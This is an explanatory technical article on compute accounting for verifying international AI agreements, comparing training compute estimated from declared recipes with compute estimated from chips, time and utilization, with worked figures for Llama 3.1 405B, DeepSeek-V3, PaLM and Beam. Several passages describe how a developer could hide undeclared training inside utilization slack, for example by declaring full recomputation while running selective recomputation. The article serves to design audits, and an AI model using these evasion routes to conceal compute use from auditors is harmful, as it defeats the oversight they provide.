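# Hardware utilization uncertainty in AI compute accounting

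## What an audit of training compute compares

Compute accounting is a proposed way to check what an AI developer has done with its computers. The developer submits a declared recipe, which states the size of the model, the amount of training data, the number formats and the phases of training. The auditor knows, at least roughly, how many chips the developer's cluster ran and for how long. The auditor can calculate how much arithmetic the declared training takes from the model size and the amount of data, then use the chips' rated speed to work out whether that training explains the chip time. If a lot of chip time remains unexplained, the cluster may also have been doing something else.

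Reinforcement learning is one kind of training that a developer might leave undeclared. In it, a language model answers problems, a procedure scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If an agreement limited this practice or required developers to report it, a developer could declare an ordinary training run, carry it out, and also use some of the same chips for reinforcement learning. Everything in the declaration would be true, and the only trace in the totals would be chip time that the declared run did not need.

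Honestly reported runs also use more chip time than the arithmetic requires, because chips spend much of a run below their rated speed. The size of the shortfall depends on the model, the cluster and the skill of the engineers. An auditor who finds excess chip time could therefore be seeing inefficiency, concealment or both. To estimate how much computation could be concealed this way, the auditor has to estimate the run's compute twice, once from the training recipe and once from the chips used.

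### The estimate from the recipe

The unit on both sides is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of arithmetic, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. The literature often writes "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either one, which causes much confusion.

A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, and it processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats one step many times over. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of text through the model and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that really came next, which yields a single measure of error, the loss. In the backward pass, it works back from the loss through the network and computes, for every weight, how a small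 change would raise or lower the error. These values together form the gradient. Then comes the update, which shifts the weights accordingly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write the step out as a pattern against which an auditor could check a developer's code:

gᵢ = ∇L(f(Xᵢ; Wᵢ))

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the batch, f is the model with its current weights Wᵢ, L is the loss, gᵢ is the gradient and u is the update rule.

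Nearly all the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication, in which each weight multiplies one incoming number and the product is added to a running sum. Those two operations mean that the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass takes another 4 FLOP because it does two comparable calculations, one to carry the error signal back to the previous layer and one to find the gradients for the weights. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, supports this split with its figure for parameters that developers freeze during training. Each frozen parameter needs 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, because the error signal still has to pass through it but its gradient isn't needed.

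The weight update adds little to the total because it takes only a few operations per weight and happens once per step, not once per token. In one of NVIDIA's benchmark configurations for a large model, a step covers 252 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, or about two million tokens.

With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the training compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D

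N has to be the number of *active* parameters. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and the idle ones require no arithmetic. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still uses the formula to compare the training compute of open models, with active parameters as N.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good worked example because its details are public. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the parameter count times the token count gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta reports.

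The formula leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to other tokens in the text. Part of the computation for attention grows with the length of the text, not with the number of parameters. Erben and colleagues compare the simple result with a more detailed calculation that accounts for this, which gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They call the difference about 6 percent, which is correct as a share of the larger figure. As a share of the smaller figure, it is closer to 7 percent.

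NVIDIA publishes a line-by-line count for the same model that shows where the difference comes from. For sequences of 8,192 tokens, it gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per sequence, about 9 percent more than 6N per token would give. About nine tenths of that excess comes from the part of attention that grows with sequence length. The count is slightly too high because it assumes every token attends to all 8,192 positions, while a model that predicts the next token attends only to the positions so far, on average half of them. Halving that term reduces the excess to about 5 percent. Meta also trained on much longer texts, around 131,000 tokens each, for about 5 percent of the run. At that length, the attention term in NVIDIA's formula exceeds 6N. With the long texts included and the attention term halved, the total is 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the figure in the European study.

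If a training recipe gives the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the lengths of the texts, an auditor can calculate the number of arithmetic operations to within a few percent. The remaining disagreement is over counting conventions, which the auditor and developer could settle in advance.

The second part of Meta's recipe, post-training, turns the raw model into a usable assistant. The company chose relatively simple methods (training on example answers, selection among sampled answers, and training on pairs of better and worse answers) and says it avoided more complex reinforcement learning because that tends to be less stable and harder to scale. Such methods can take very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that the training on answer pairs for Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one part in eighty thousand of the original training.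 Comparing totals cannot reveal an undeclared job of that size. Baker and colleagues accordingly limit their subject to thousands of chips running for several months, and a hidden use of a cluster could be detected this way only at roughly that scale.

### The estimate from the chips

The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. An accelerator's peak throughput is the maximum FLOP/s listed on its data sheet for a given number format. Shorter formats have higher peaks. An H100's peak in FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits, is twice its peak in the 16-bit format BF16.

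An auditor who reads the wrong peak speed off a chip's data sheet will be off by a factor of two. NVIDIA (2024) lists the standard H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, but notes in a footnote that this figure assumes sparsity and that the speed without it is half as high. With sparsity, half the weights in every small group are zero, so the chip can skip them. A dense run like Llama's doesn't use sparsity, so the right peak for it is 989 trillion FLOP/s. Confusingly, 1,979 trillion is also the correct figure for FP8 without sparsity.

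Even the correct advertised peak is a nominal figure. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes a system for training models on consumer hardware, reports that a single large matrix multiplication ran at about 270 trillion FLOP/s on an NVIDIA L40S, compared with an advertised 362 trillion. On an RTX 4090, it reports about 103 percent of the official peak. Peak throughput is best treated as a fixed reference value for each chip, which some chips can slightly exceed.

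The second estimate of training compute is a product of four terms:

C = chips × peak throughput × time × utilization

Utilization is the average fraction of peak throughput that the chips achieve. At a utilization of 1, each chip performs 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 38 billion chip-seconds, or 10.7 million accelerator-hours. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator allocated for one hour, whether or not it does useful work. Meta's 16,384 chips would have finished in 27 days. The more detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP raises the requirement to 11.4 million accelerator-hours. Real runs take a multiple of these times because their utilization is lower. A utilization of 0.5 would double them.

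An auditor can get the first three of the four terms from fairly ordinary evidence. Inspectors can count chips, and cloud companies already record for billing which machines a customer had and for how long. Electricity meters on the servers could provide a further check on running time. The peak comes from the data sheet once the auditor knows the number format. The format depends on the training recipe, and a developer that trained in FP8 but declared BF16 would have had up to twice the declared arithmetic available. For chips that handle several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest, even though this may overstate the compute.

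An auditor cannot calculate how much arithmetic a cluster did from the number of chips and their running time alone, because chips spend some of that time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. According to the European study, utilization typically ranges from 20 to 60 percent when training language models, so the same cluster could do three times as much arithmetic in a month at the top of the range as at the bottom. That uncertainty is much larger than the few percent in dispute on the recipe side.

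Could the auditor not simply ask the developer for the figure? Developers do track it, usually as model FLOP utilization (MFU), which counts only the operations that the training calculation requires in principle, or else as hardware FLOP utilization (HFU), which also counts operations that the chips repeat. But as Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out, MFU calculations start from the number of tokens processed. In other words, the developer works the figure out like this:

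utilization = 6ND ÷ (chips × peak throughput × time)

If the auditor calculates utilization from the declared recipe and puts it back into the hardware formula, chips, peak and time cancel, leaving C = 6ND. The two estimates would then agree exactly even if a third of the cluster had spent the month on something else, because the extra chip time would only lower the calculated utilization. For the comparison to test anything, the auditor needs an estimate of utilization that does not come from the declared recipe.

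### From estimating compute to accounting for it

The term "compute accounting" originally had a narrower meaning. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) uses it for techniques that estimate how much compute a cloud customer has consumed on a particular cluster. A regulator may want to know whether the customer could have carried out a training run above some reporting threshold, and the customer's total consumption is an upper limit on the size of any single job. The simplest technique uses the hardware formula with an assumed average utilization, which is 34 percent in one of the paper's examples.

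Baker and colleagues use the term in a stricter sense. The auditor establishes how much compute a cluster supplied, then checks that declared uses account for a high fraction of it, ideally all. If the fraction is high enough, no large undeclared use can have taken place on that cluster, though the method cannot rule out such use on clusters the auditor does not know about. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar aim, in which a data center's operator adds up its verified uses and shows that too little compute is left for a violation. From here on, "compute accounting" means this comparison between the compute supplied and the compute accounted for by known uses.

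The change of purpose requires much greater accuracy. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates from the recipe and hardware methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs. That is accurate enough for the Act. Half the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is still well above the threshold. In an account of a whole cluster, an error of a factor of two could hide a second training run as large as the declared one.

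An account of a cluster's compute also has to include work that a model's own total can omit. The European study recommends leaving discarded experiments out of a model's total because they did not directly shape its final weights. But those experiments still used chip time, as did any service to customers that ran on the same machines. An honest developer who lists only the finished model will therefore seem to have a lot of compute unaccounted for.

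The slack is the compute that could be missing from a declaration that still looks plausible. If a cluster could have done 100 units of arithmetic at peak, and a declaration presented as complete adds up to 40, the figures fit an honest developer working at 40 percent utilization. But if the auditor cannot rule out that the developer's software reached 50 percent, the declared work might have needed only 80 units of capacity, leaving a fifth of the cluster's time free. At 50 percent utilization, the developer could have used that time for 10 units of undeclared work, a quarter of the declared total. The slack exists even if the developer did no undeclared work, because its size depends on the highest utilization that the auditor has to treat as possible.

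## What a utilization figure measures

To put a limit on the slack, an auditor needs utilization figures, whether from the developer, published reports on similar runs, or monitoring software. These figures often differ only because people calculated them differently. For example, utilization for the training run of the language model DeepSeek-V3 ranges from 17 to 44 percent depending on the conventions used. To use a percentage, an auditor must know which operations the developer counted and which peak throughput the developer divided them by.

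### Busy chips and useful arithmetic

The utilization figure that is easiest to get, and least useful, is the "GPU utilization" percentage in nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool. It is the share of the last sampling period in which at least one program was running on the chip. An H100 has 132 processing units, but a program that used only one of them for the whole period would produce a reading of 100 percent. So would a program that did no arithmetic and only waited for data from other chips. The reading is decent evidence that somebody was using the chip, but you can't infer much from it about how much arithmetic the chip did.

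The two figures that do measure arithmetic are hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) and model FLOP utilization (MFU):

HFU = hardware FLOP per second ÷ peak throughput

MFU = model FLOP per second ÷ peak throughput

Hardware FLOP are all the operations the chips executed. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines model FLOP as the operations that one forward and one backward pass require, regardless of the software or the chips. A cluster's peak is the sum of its chips' peaks.

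MFU is also a ratio of times. If the model FLOP of a training step would take 4 seconds at peak and the step actually takes 10, the MFU is 40 percent. This is useful to engineers because doubling the MFU halves the training time. HFU doesn't have this property. *Performance metrics*, part of the documentation for the training framework MaxText, warns that hardware FLOP depend on how the program is written, so a program that repeats more of its work can have a higher HFU without training any faster.

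An auditor can use both figures, since HFU measures what the chips did and MFU measures how much training resulted. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction between unique and repeated operations, because an account of a cluster's compute has to include the repeated ones.

### How recomputation separates the two

Most deliberate repetition in training is recomputation, which saves memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and in a large model these can take up more memory than the chips have. The software can discard most of them and repeat part of the forward pass when the backward pass needs them. With full recomputation, the chips repeat the entire forward pass.

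An extra forward pass adds 2N FLOP to the usual 6N per token, so the chips execute 8N while the model FLOP stay at 6N:

HFU ÷ MFU = 8N ÷ 6N = 4/3

A run with full recomputation and an HFU of 40 percent therefore has an MFU of 30 percent. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* uses this ratio to compare results from different systems. It takes older benchmark figures that included recomputation and multiplies them by 0.75, which gives an MFU of 32 to 39 percent, so the original figures must have been around 43 to 52 percent.

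Chowdhery and colleagues at Google introduced MFU in their 2022 paper on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips. They reported an MFU of 46.2 percent and an HFU of 57.8 percent for that run. HFU was therefore 1.25 times MFU, somewhat less than the 4/3 expected if the chips had repeated the whole forward pass. If recomputation explains the whole difference between the two figures, the chips repeated about three quarters of the forward pass.

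Engineering partly determines how much computation a developer has to repeat. *Reducing Activation Recomputation* measured the time for one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model. The forward and backward passes together took 19.6 milliseconds without recomputation and 27.2 with full recomputation, an increase of 39 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected from the count of operations. The backward pass took less than twice as long as the forward pass because it overlapped some of its communication with arithmetic, so an extra forward pass added more than a third to the total time.

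The paper's alternative is selective recomputation, which repeats only the parts of attention that need a lot of memory and little arithmetic. Together with a better way of dividing activations among the chips, it reduced the extra time for that layer to 4 percent. For a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), the same changes cut the time per training step from 18.13 to 13.75 seconds. The paper gives an MFU of 51.4 percent for the faster version, so the MFU of the slower one must have been about 39 percent.

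The HFU barely changed, from a calculated figure of about 52 percent with full recomputation to a reported 52.8 percent with the faster, selective version. Even that difference may not be real, because the selective method repeats the forward part of attention once, but the paper's formula for hardware FLOP adds it three times. If it were added once, the selective version's HFU would also be just under 52 percent.

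The chips worked at nearly the same speed in both versions, but the selective version needed 24 percent less time. A developer could therefore declare full recomputation, use the selective method, and spend almost a quarter of the cluster's time on undeclared work. If that work kept the chips equally busy, an auditor's correct measurement of HFU would match the declaration.

### Can recomputation explain a ratio of 1.5?

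Scher and Thiergart give an example in which a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP while the chips execute 1.5 × 10²⁵, and they attribute the difference to recomputation. But recomputation normally repeats each operation at most once, and a full extra forward pass brings the total to only 1.33 × 10²⁵. Reaching 1.5 × 10²⁵ by recomputation alone would take one and a half extra forward passes, or 9N FLOP per token in total. Otherwise, something else would have to raise the 1.33 × 10²⁵ total by another 12.5 percent.

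Padding could add a little computation. GPUs multiply matrices in tiles of fixed size, and when a matrix doesn't fill its last tiles, the software fills the remaining space with zeros, which the chip still processes. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) measured this on NVIDIA chips in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*. For square matrices with at least 4,096 rows, padding added 2 to 3 percent on average when the dimensions were multiples of 128, and about 5 percent when they weren't. The worst cases were about 9 and 12 percent, respectively. Padding could therefore close the gap only if nearly every multiplication in the run were as bad as these worst cases. Padding can add more than 50 percent for small matrices, but developers rarely use them to train large models.

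A more plausible explanation is that the developer declared 6ND, which leaves out the part of attention that grows with text length. Including that part would add only about 5 percent for Llama 3.1 405B on texts of 8,192 tokens, but nearly 13 percent for DeepSeek-V3 (calculated below). In a model like DeepSeek-V3, this addition and full recomputation would together bring the ratio to almost exactly 1.5. The chips might also have repeated one training step in eight after failures.

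The example is possible only if there is a cause besides recomputation, which the developer would have to name. If an auditor accepted recomputation as the whole explanation, about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 17 percent of the declared run, would remain unexplained.

### Which peak to divide by

Both MFU and HFU depend on the choice of peak throughput, which varies most with number format. Peak throughput doubles from BF16 to FP8, and NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips add a 4-bit format, FP4, with a peak at least twice that of FP8. Real runs gain much less than this from shorter formats, because many delays are unrelated to multiplication speed.

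As a result, a developer can make a run faster and see its utilization fall. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's training software, reports speeds for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. Each chip reached 857 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 1,048 trillion in MXFP8, a variant of FP8. The MXFP8 run was 22 percent faster, but its utilization was 39 percent lower when each run is measured against the peak for its own format. The two runs also divided the work among the chips differently, so format may not account for the whole change.

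Most runs that use FP8 also do some of their arithmetic in BF16, so neither peak is quite right. If P is the BF16 peak and the chips do a fraction f of their operations in FP8 at twice that speed, the fastest they could possibly go is

P ÷ (1 − f/2)

With 80 percent of the operations in FP8, for instance, this would be 1.67 times the BF16 peak. People often use the BF16 peak for all operations instead. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that train and run language models, does so for every chip. Under that convention, a run mostly in FP8 could in theory exceed 100 percent utilization.

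Dividing by the sparse rating for an ordinary dense run introduces another factor-of-two error, halving the reported utilization. For the same run, dividing by the sparse FP8 rating gives one quarter of the utilization obtained by dividing by the dense BF16 rating.

Clock speed has a smaller effect. Each of the H100's 132 processing units can do 4,096 operations per clock cycle in 16-bit formats, so the official peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s implies a clock of 1.83 gigahertz. Pedersen and colleagues point out that data-sheet peaks assume the maximum clock, while the chip constantly adjusts its clock to its power draw and temperature, sometimes by hundreds of megahertz several times a second. At a sustained 1.5 gigahertz, an H100 could do at most 811 trillion FLOP/s, or 82 percent of the official peak. A developer might reasonably divide by this lower peak instead, but that would turn a utilization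 of 35 percent into 43 percent.

### One training run with several utilizations

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of these conventions because its developer published most of the inputs. DeepSeek (2024) reports that the model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and that pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million accelerator-hours on NVIDIA H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s.

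Model FLOP: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.29 × 10²⁴

Chip time: 2.664 million hours × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10⁹ seconds

Average speed: 343 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip

This speed is 35 percent of the BF16 peak and 17 percent of the FP8 peak. DeepSeek used a mixture of formats in training, with much of the computation in FP8, so a fair figure would be between the two.

An auditor can estimate total compute from either percentage by multiplying it by the matching peak. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers use the hardware formula to report each customer's compute. The formula works, but a provider could easily multiply the FP8 peak from the data sheet by a typical BF16-based utilization from the literature, and would then report twice the real amount.

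The two percentages also give different impressions of how much faster the run could have gone. At 35 percent, the run looks fairly ordinary for a large language model, while at 17 percent it looks as if better software might have doubled its speed and freed half the cluster's time. To judge which impression is closer to the truth, an auditor would also need to know what speeds other developers have reached with the same mix of formats.

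DeepSeek staff later published higher figures. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports an MFU of 43.73 percent under one convention and 38.94 percent under another, both relative to the BF16 peak. The chips, speed and peak are the same as in the calculation above, so the staff must have counted operations differently.

### Which operations to count

The PaLM paper counted the part of attention that 6N leaves out. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives that paper's formula for the highest possible number of tokens per second:

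R = P ÷ (6N + 12LHQT)

P is the peak throughput, L is the number of layers, H is the number of attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention in each layer), Q is the size of each head, and T is the number of tokens in the text. The term 12LHQT counts attention between every pair of tokens, although the model uses only about half of them and efficient software skips most of the others. Some developers use this full count, and others halve it, which they call the causal convention.

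Zhao and colleagues' higher figure counts attention in full, and their lower one uses the causal convention. The throughput they report, 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, is consistent with this. It works out to about 1,540 tokens per second per chip, so their two speeds of 432 and 385 trillion FLOP/s correspond to 280 and 250 billion FLOP per token. The difference of 30 billion is the half of attention that the causal convention leaves out. Subtracting the other half from 250 billion leaves 220 billion, very close to the 222 billion that 6N gives for 37 billion active parameters.

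| Operations counted | FLOP per token | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6N only | 222 billion | 35% | 17% |
| 6N plus half of attention | 250 billion | 39% | 19% |
| 6N plus all of attention | 280 billion | 44% | 22% |

The highest figure in the table is two and a half times the lowest, though all six describe the same chips doing the same work.

The full count exceeds 6N by about 27 percent for DeepSeek-V3 at a text length of 4,096 tokens, compared with about 9 percent for Llama 3.1 405B at 8,192 tokens. Attention makes up a larger share of DeepSeek-V3's total because a mixture-of-experts design greatly reduces the number of active parameters but doesn't reduce attention to the same extent.

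Attention also takes a larger share of operations as texts get longer. MaxText's documentation puts it at about 10 percent for texts of 8,000 tokens and perhaps 90 percent for 128,000. The second number seems high for a typical model, because attention per token grows in proportion to length, so a 10 percent share at the shorter length should become about 64 percent at the longer one. Even at 64 percent, the choice of convention matters a great deal. If a developer reports an MFU of 40 percent with attention counted in full, the causal convention would reduce it to 38 percent for the shorter texts and 27 percent for the longer ones.

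Some models restrict attention to a window of recent tokens, which reduces the number of operations much further. MaxText changed its calculation to account for this, and also switched from the full count to the causal one. Logs from different versions of the same framework can therefore show different utilizations for identical runs.

Another large error is to count a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters instead of its active ones. *CCL-Bench 1.0* uses the active number but falls back on the total if the active number is missing. For DeepSeek-V3, this would raise the utilization from 35 percent to over 600 percent, an obvious error. In a model that uses half its parameters for each token, a true 20 percent would become a believable 40. Older formulas also don't work for some components of newer designs, and Pedersen and colleagues found a job whose software had overstated its MFU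 for this reason.

### Which hours to count

Engineers often calculate MFU from the time of a typical training step, which leaves out failures, restarts and other interruptions. Some tools also leave out time within the step. For runs on Google's TPUs, *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides the model FLOP by only the time the chip spent executing the operations that contain them. This excludes any waiting between those operations, so the utilization comes out higher than it would for the whole step.

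The DeepSeek-V3 hours seem to have a similar problem, though they look like a total for the whole run. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 accelerator-hours, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the published 2.664 million. The daily throughput that Zhao and colleagues report gives almost the same rate, about 180,200 hours per trillion tokens. The total therefore leaves no time for interruptions, and DeepSeek probably calculated it from the run's steady speed instead of adding up logged hours. DeepSeek says that training was very stable and never had to return to an earlier state of the model, so the real total may not have been much higher. But a cloud provider's records would probably show more than 2.664 million hours, and an auditor who took the published number literally would treat the difference as suspicious.

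Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) avoids this confusion by giving two utilization figures for its model, 21 percent while training was running steadily and 18 percent on average. It also states that the company calculated them by counting 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, leaving out attention and recomputation, and dividing by a dense BF16 peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s.

With that information, an outsider can convert the percentage into chip time. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and Reflection AI pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took 3.34 × 10²⁴ model FLOP. If the 18 percent average applies to all of pretraining, the run needed about 2.3 million accelerator-hours. At a steady 21 percent, it would have needed just under 2 million. An auditor could compare the 2.3 million figure directly with billing records.

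### What a declaration has to state

To make its utilization figure checkable, a developer would have to declare:

- the number of tokens processed, the number of chips and the hours, with interruptions either included or listed separately
- the number of active parameters
- the lengths of the texts in each phase of training, the kind of attention and whether the count includes all of it, half or none
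- the peak throughput in FLOP/s, and whether it is a dense rating at the official clock
- the number formats and roughly what share of the operations used each one
- which parts of the forward pass the chips repeated

Erben and colleagues call for standard methods of measuring training compute, and a standard could settle several of these points. The raw numbers would still be more useful than any percentage, because an auditor can use the tokens, chips and hours to calculate utilization under any convention and to compare runs whose developers chose different ones.

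Reflection AI's disclosure covers most of the list, but its 6N convention works less well for long texts. Beam can handle a million tokens at once, and at such lengths attention can require far more arithmetic than 6N. If the company applied the formula to Beam's long-text training, the chips would appear much less efficient than they were. An auditor could correct for that with the text lengths and details of the attention design.

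The last item on the list is the hardest to check. MFU excludes recomputation by definition, so even a correctly reported MFU does not show how much work the chips repeated. The auditor needs a separate statement of what was repeated and evidence for it, such as a calculation showing that the activations would not have fitted into the chips' memory without recomputation.

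## Where capacity is lost during a training run

Chips will spend much of a training run below their peak, even if the developer documents every counting convention. Some capacity is lost within each training step, while chips wait for data from memory or for one another. Some is also lost between steps, when a failure forces the run to restart. An auditor needs to know how large each loss can be in an honest developer's run, and which losses a reported MFU already includes.

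### Losses within a training step

A chip can do arithmetic only on numbers that have arrived from its memory. An H100 can move about 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from memory, so it must do about 295 operations per byte moved to reach its BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Large matrix multiplications easily exceed this ratio. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations and moves about 6n² bytes (two matrices in and one out, at two bytes per number), which is n/3 operations per byte. With 8,192 rows, that is about 2,700.

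Adding two lists of numbers takes only one operation for every six bytes moved to or from memory, so an H100 runs at less than a thousandth of its peak while doing it. Such memory-bound operations, which include rescaling numbers between layers and updating the weights, take time but add almost nothing to the FLOP count. If a step spends 8 seconds on matrix multiplications at 80 percent of peak and 2 seconds on memory-bound operations, its overall utilization is about 64 percent.

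*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, lists memory bandwidth first among the causes of low utilization. It describes utilization above 75 percent as very unlikely, even on a single chip. It adds that memory speed has improved less than arithmetic speed, so a newer chip can easily have lower utilization than an older one on the same work.

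Chips also lose capacity when they communicate with each other. Large models don't fit on one chip, and developers divide the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips runs its own copy of the model on different texts, and the groups add up their gradients at the end of the step. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication and exchange partial results in every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips handles a different block of layers.

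The delay in these exchanges depends on the distance between GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several buildings. Compared with the delay within a rack, the delay is 7 times as long between racks in the same section of the network, 15 times as long between sections and 30 times as long between buildings. Developers therefore keep the most frequent exchanges between nearby GPUs. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta kept tensor parallelism within groups of eight GPUs, each group in a single server.

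Software can reduce the time lost to communication by running it during arithmetic. If a step has 10 seconds of arithmetic and 4 seconds of communication, and 3 of those 4 seconds overlap with the arithmetic, the step takes 11 seconds and loses 9 percent of its time. The amount of overlap depends largely on engineering effort. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* that communication was the limiting factor in many of the most expensive jobs on Google's TPUs, and Google developed a technique to overlap more of it with arithmetic.

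Pipeline parallelism adds a loss that is easy to calculate. The software splits each batch into m microbatches and sends them one after another through p stages, each of which holds part of the model. Suppose that every stage needs a time τ for the forward and backward passes of one microbatch. Each stage then works for mτ in total. But the last stage can't start until the first microbatch has passed through the p − 1 stages before it, and at the end of the step the first stage has to wait for the last microbatch's backward pass to return through the same stages. These two waits add up to (p − 1)τ, and every stage has the same total idle time, some of it at the start and some at the end. So

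step time = (m + p − 1) × τ

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, the chips are idle 48 percent of the time. With 32 microbatches the idle share is 32 percent, and with 128 it is about 10 percent.

Developers can't simply use more microbatches, because the number of texts in a batch affects how well the model learns. Meta used batches of 2,048 texts for most of Llama 3.1 405B's training. On 8,192 GPUs, the model had 64 data-parallel copies, and each copy received 32 texts per step. On 16,384 GPUs, it had 128 copies, and each received 16 texts. Meta reports that MFU fell from 43 to 41 percent and attributes the drop to each copy receiving fewer texts.

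If each text was its own microbatch, the simple formula would predict a much larger fall, because Meta's 16 pipeline stages would have been idle for 32 and then 48 percent of the time. Meta reduced the idle time by giving each chip several smaller, non-adjacent blocks of layers, so that chips could start sooner. With v blocks per chip, the idle share becomes

(p − 1) ÷ (vm + p − 1)

With eight blocks per chip, for instance, it would have risen from 5.5 to 10.5 percent, enough to lower an MFU of 43 percent to about 41 percent. Two honestly reported runs of the same model with the same software can therefore differ in utilization just because one used more chips.

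Mixture-of-experts models also lose capacity when work is divided unevenly among chips. Their sub-networks, called experts, usually sit on different chips, and a learned rule assigns each token to certain experts. If one expert receives more tokens than the others, the other chips sit idle until its chip finishes. Suppose that the experts take up half of the step when tokens are evenly distributed, and that the busiest chip receives 30 percent more tokens than average. The step then lasts 15 percent longer, and utilization falls by 13 percent. The imbalance changes as the model learns, so a developer can't fully predict it from the design.

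High power draw or heat can force a chip to lower its clock speed, which also reduces MFU measured against the official peak. During the training of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta saw throughput vary by 1 to 2 percent over the day because higher midday temperatures affected the chips' clocks.

These losses multiply. Take an invented run whose clock averages 90 percent of the official one and whose multiplications reach 85 percent of what that clock allows. It loses 15 percent of its time to memory-bound operations, 8 percent to communication, 10 percent to pipeline idling and 13 percent to uneven routing:

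0.90 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.87 = 0.47

If each of the six factors were 5 percentage points higher, the result would be 65 percent. An auditor would find it hard to dispute a 5-point difference in any one of them, but together these differences change the run's chip time by more than a quarter.

### Utilization in large training runs

Erben and colleagues note that developers rarely report their training compute, so published utilization figures come from a small and probably unrepresentative group. The table starts with figures published in 2025 and 2026, followed by older ones that are mainly of historical interest.

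| Model | Chips | Format of the peak | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published in 2025–2026** | | | |
| Beam (Reflection AI, 2026) | chips with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s | BF16 | 21% while running steadily, 18% on average |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA speed test (2026) | 256 GB200 | BF16 | about 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA speed test (2026) | 256 GB200 | MXFP8 | about 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (trained in 2024, MFU published in 2025) | 2,048 H800 | BF16, though much of the arithmetic was in FP8 | 39% or 44%, depending on how attention is counted |
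| **Older** | | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 38–43% |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 46% |
| LaMDA (Google, 2022) | TPU v3 | BF16 | 56.5%, possibly not MFU |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | V100 | FP16 | 25%, possibly not MFU |

NVIDIA published its test results as speeds, so the percentages here assume a dense peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and twice that in MXFP8. The tests measured only steady running on a small number of chips, so a full training run on the same hardware could well have lower utilization.

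Beam's chips each performed about 470 trillion FLOP/s, more than the 400 trillion Meta reports for Llama 3.1 405B. Beam's utilization was still only 21 percent, compared with Llama's 41 percent on 16,384 chips, because the peak of Beam's chips was more than twice as high. The models also differ, since Beam is a mixture-of-experts model and Llama is dense. An auditor who expected 40 percent from Beam because Llama had achieved it would suspect, perhaps wrongly, that about half of Beam's chip time had gone to something else.

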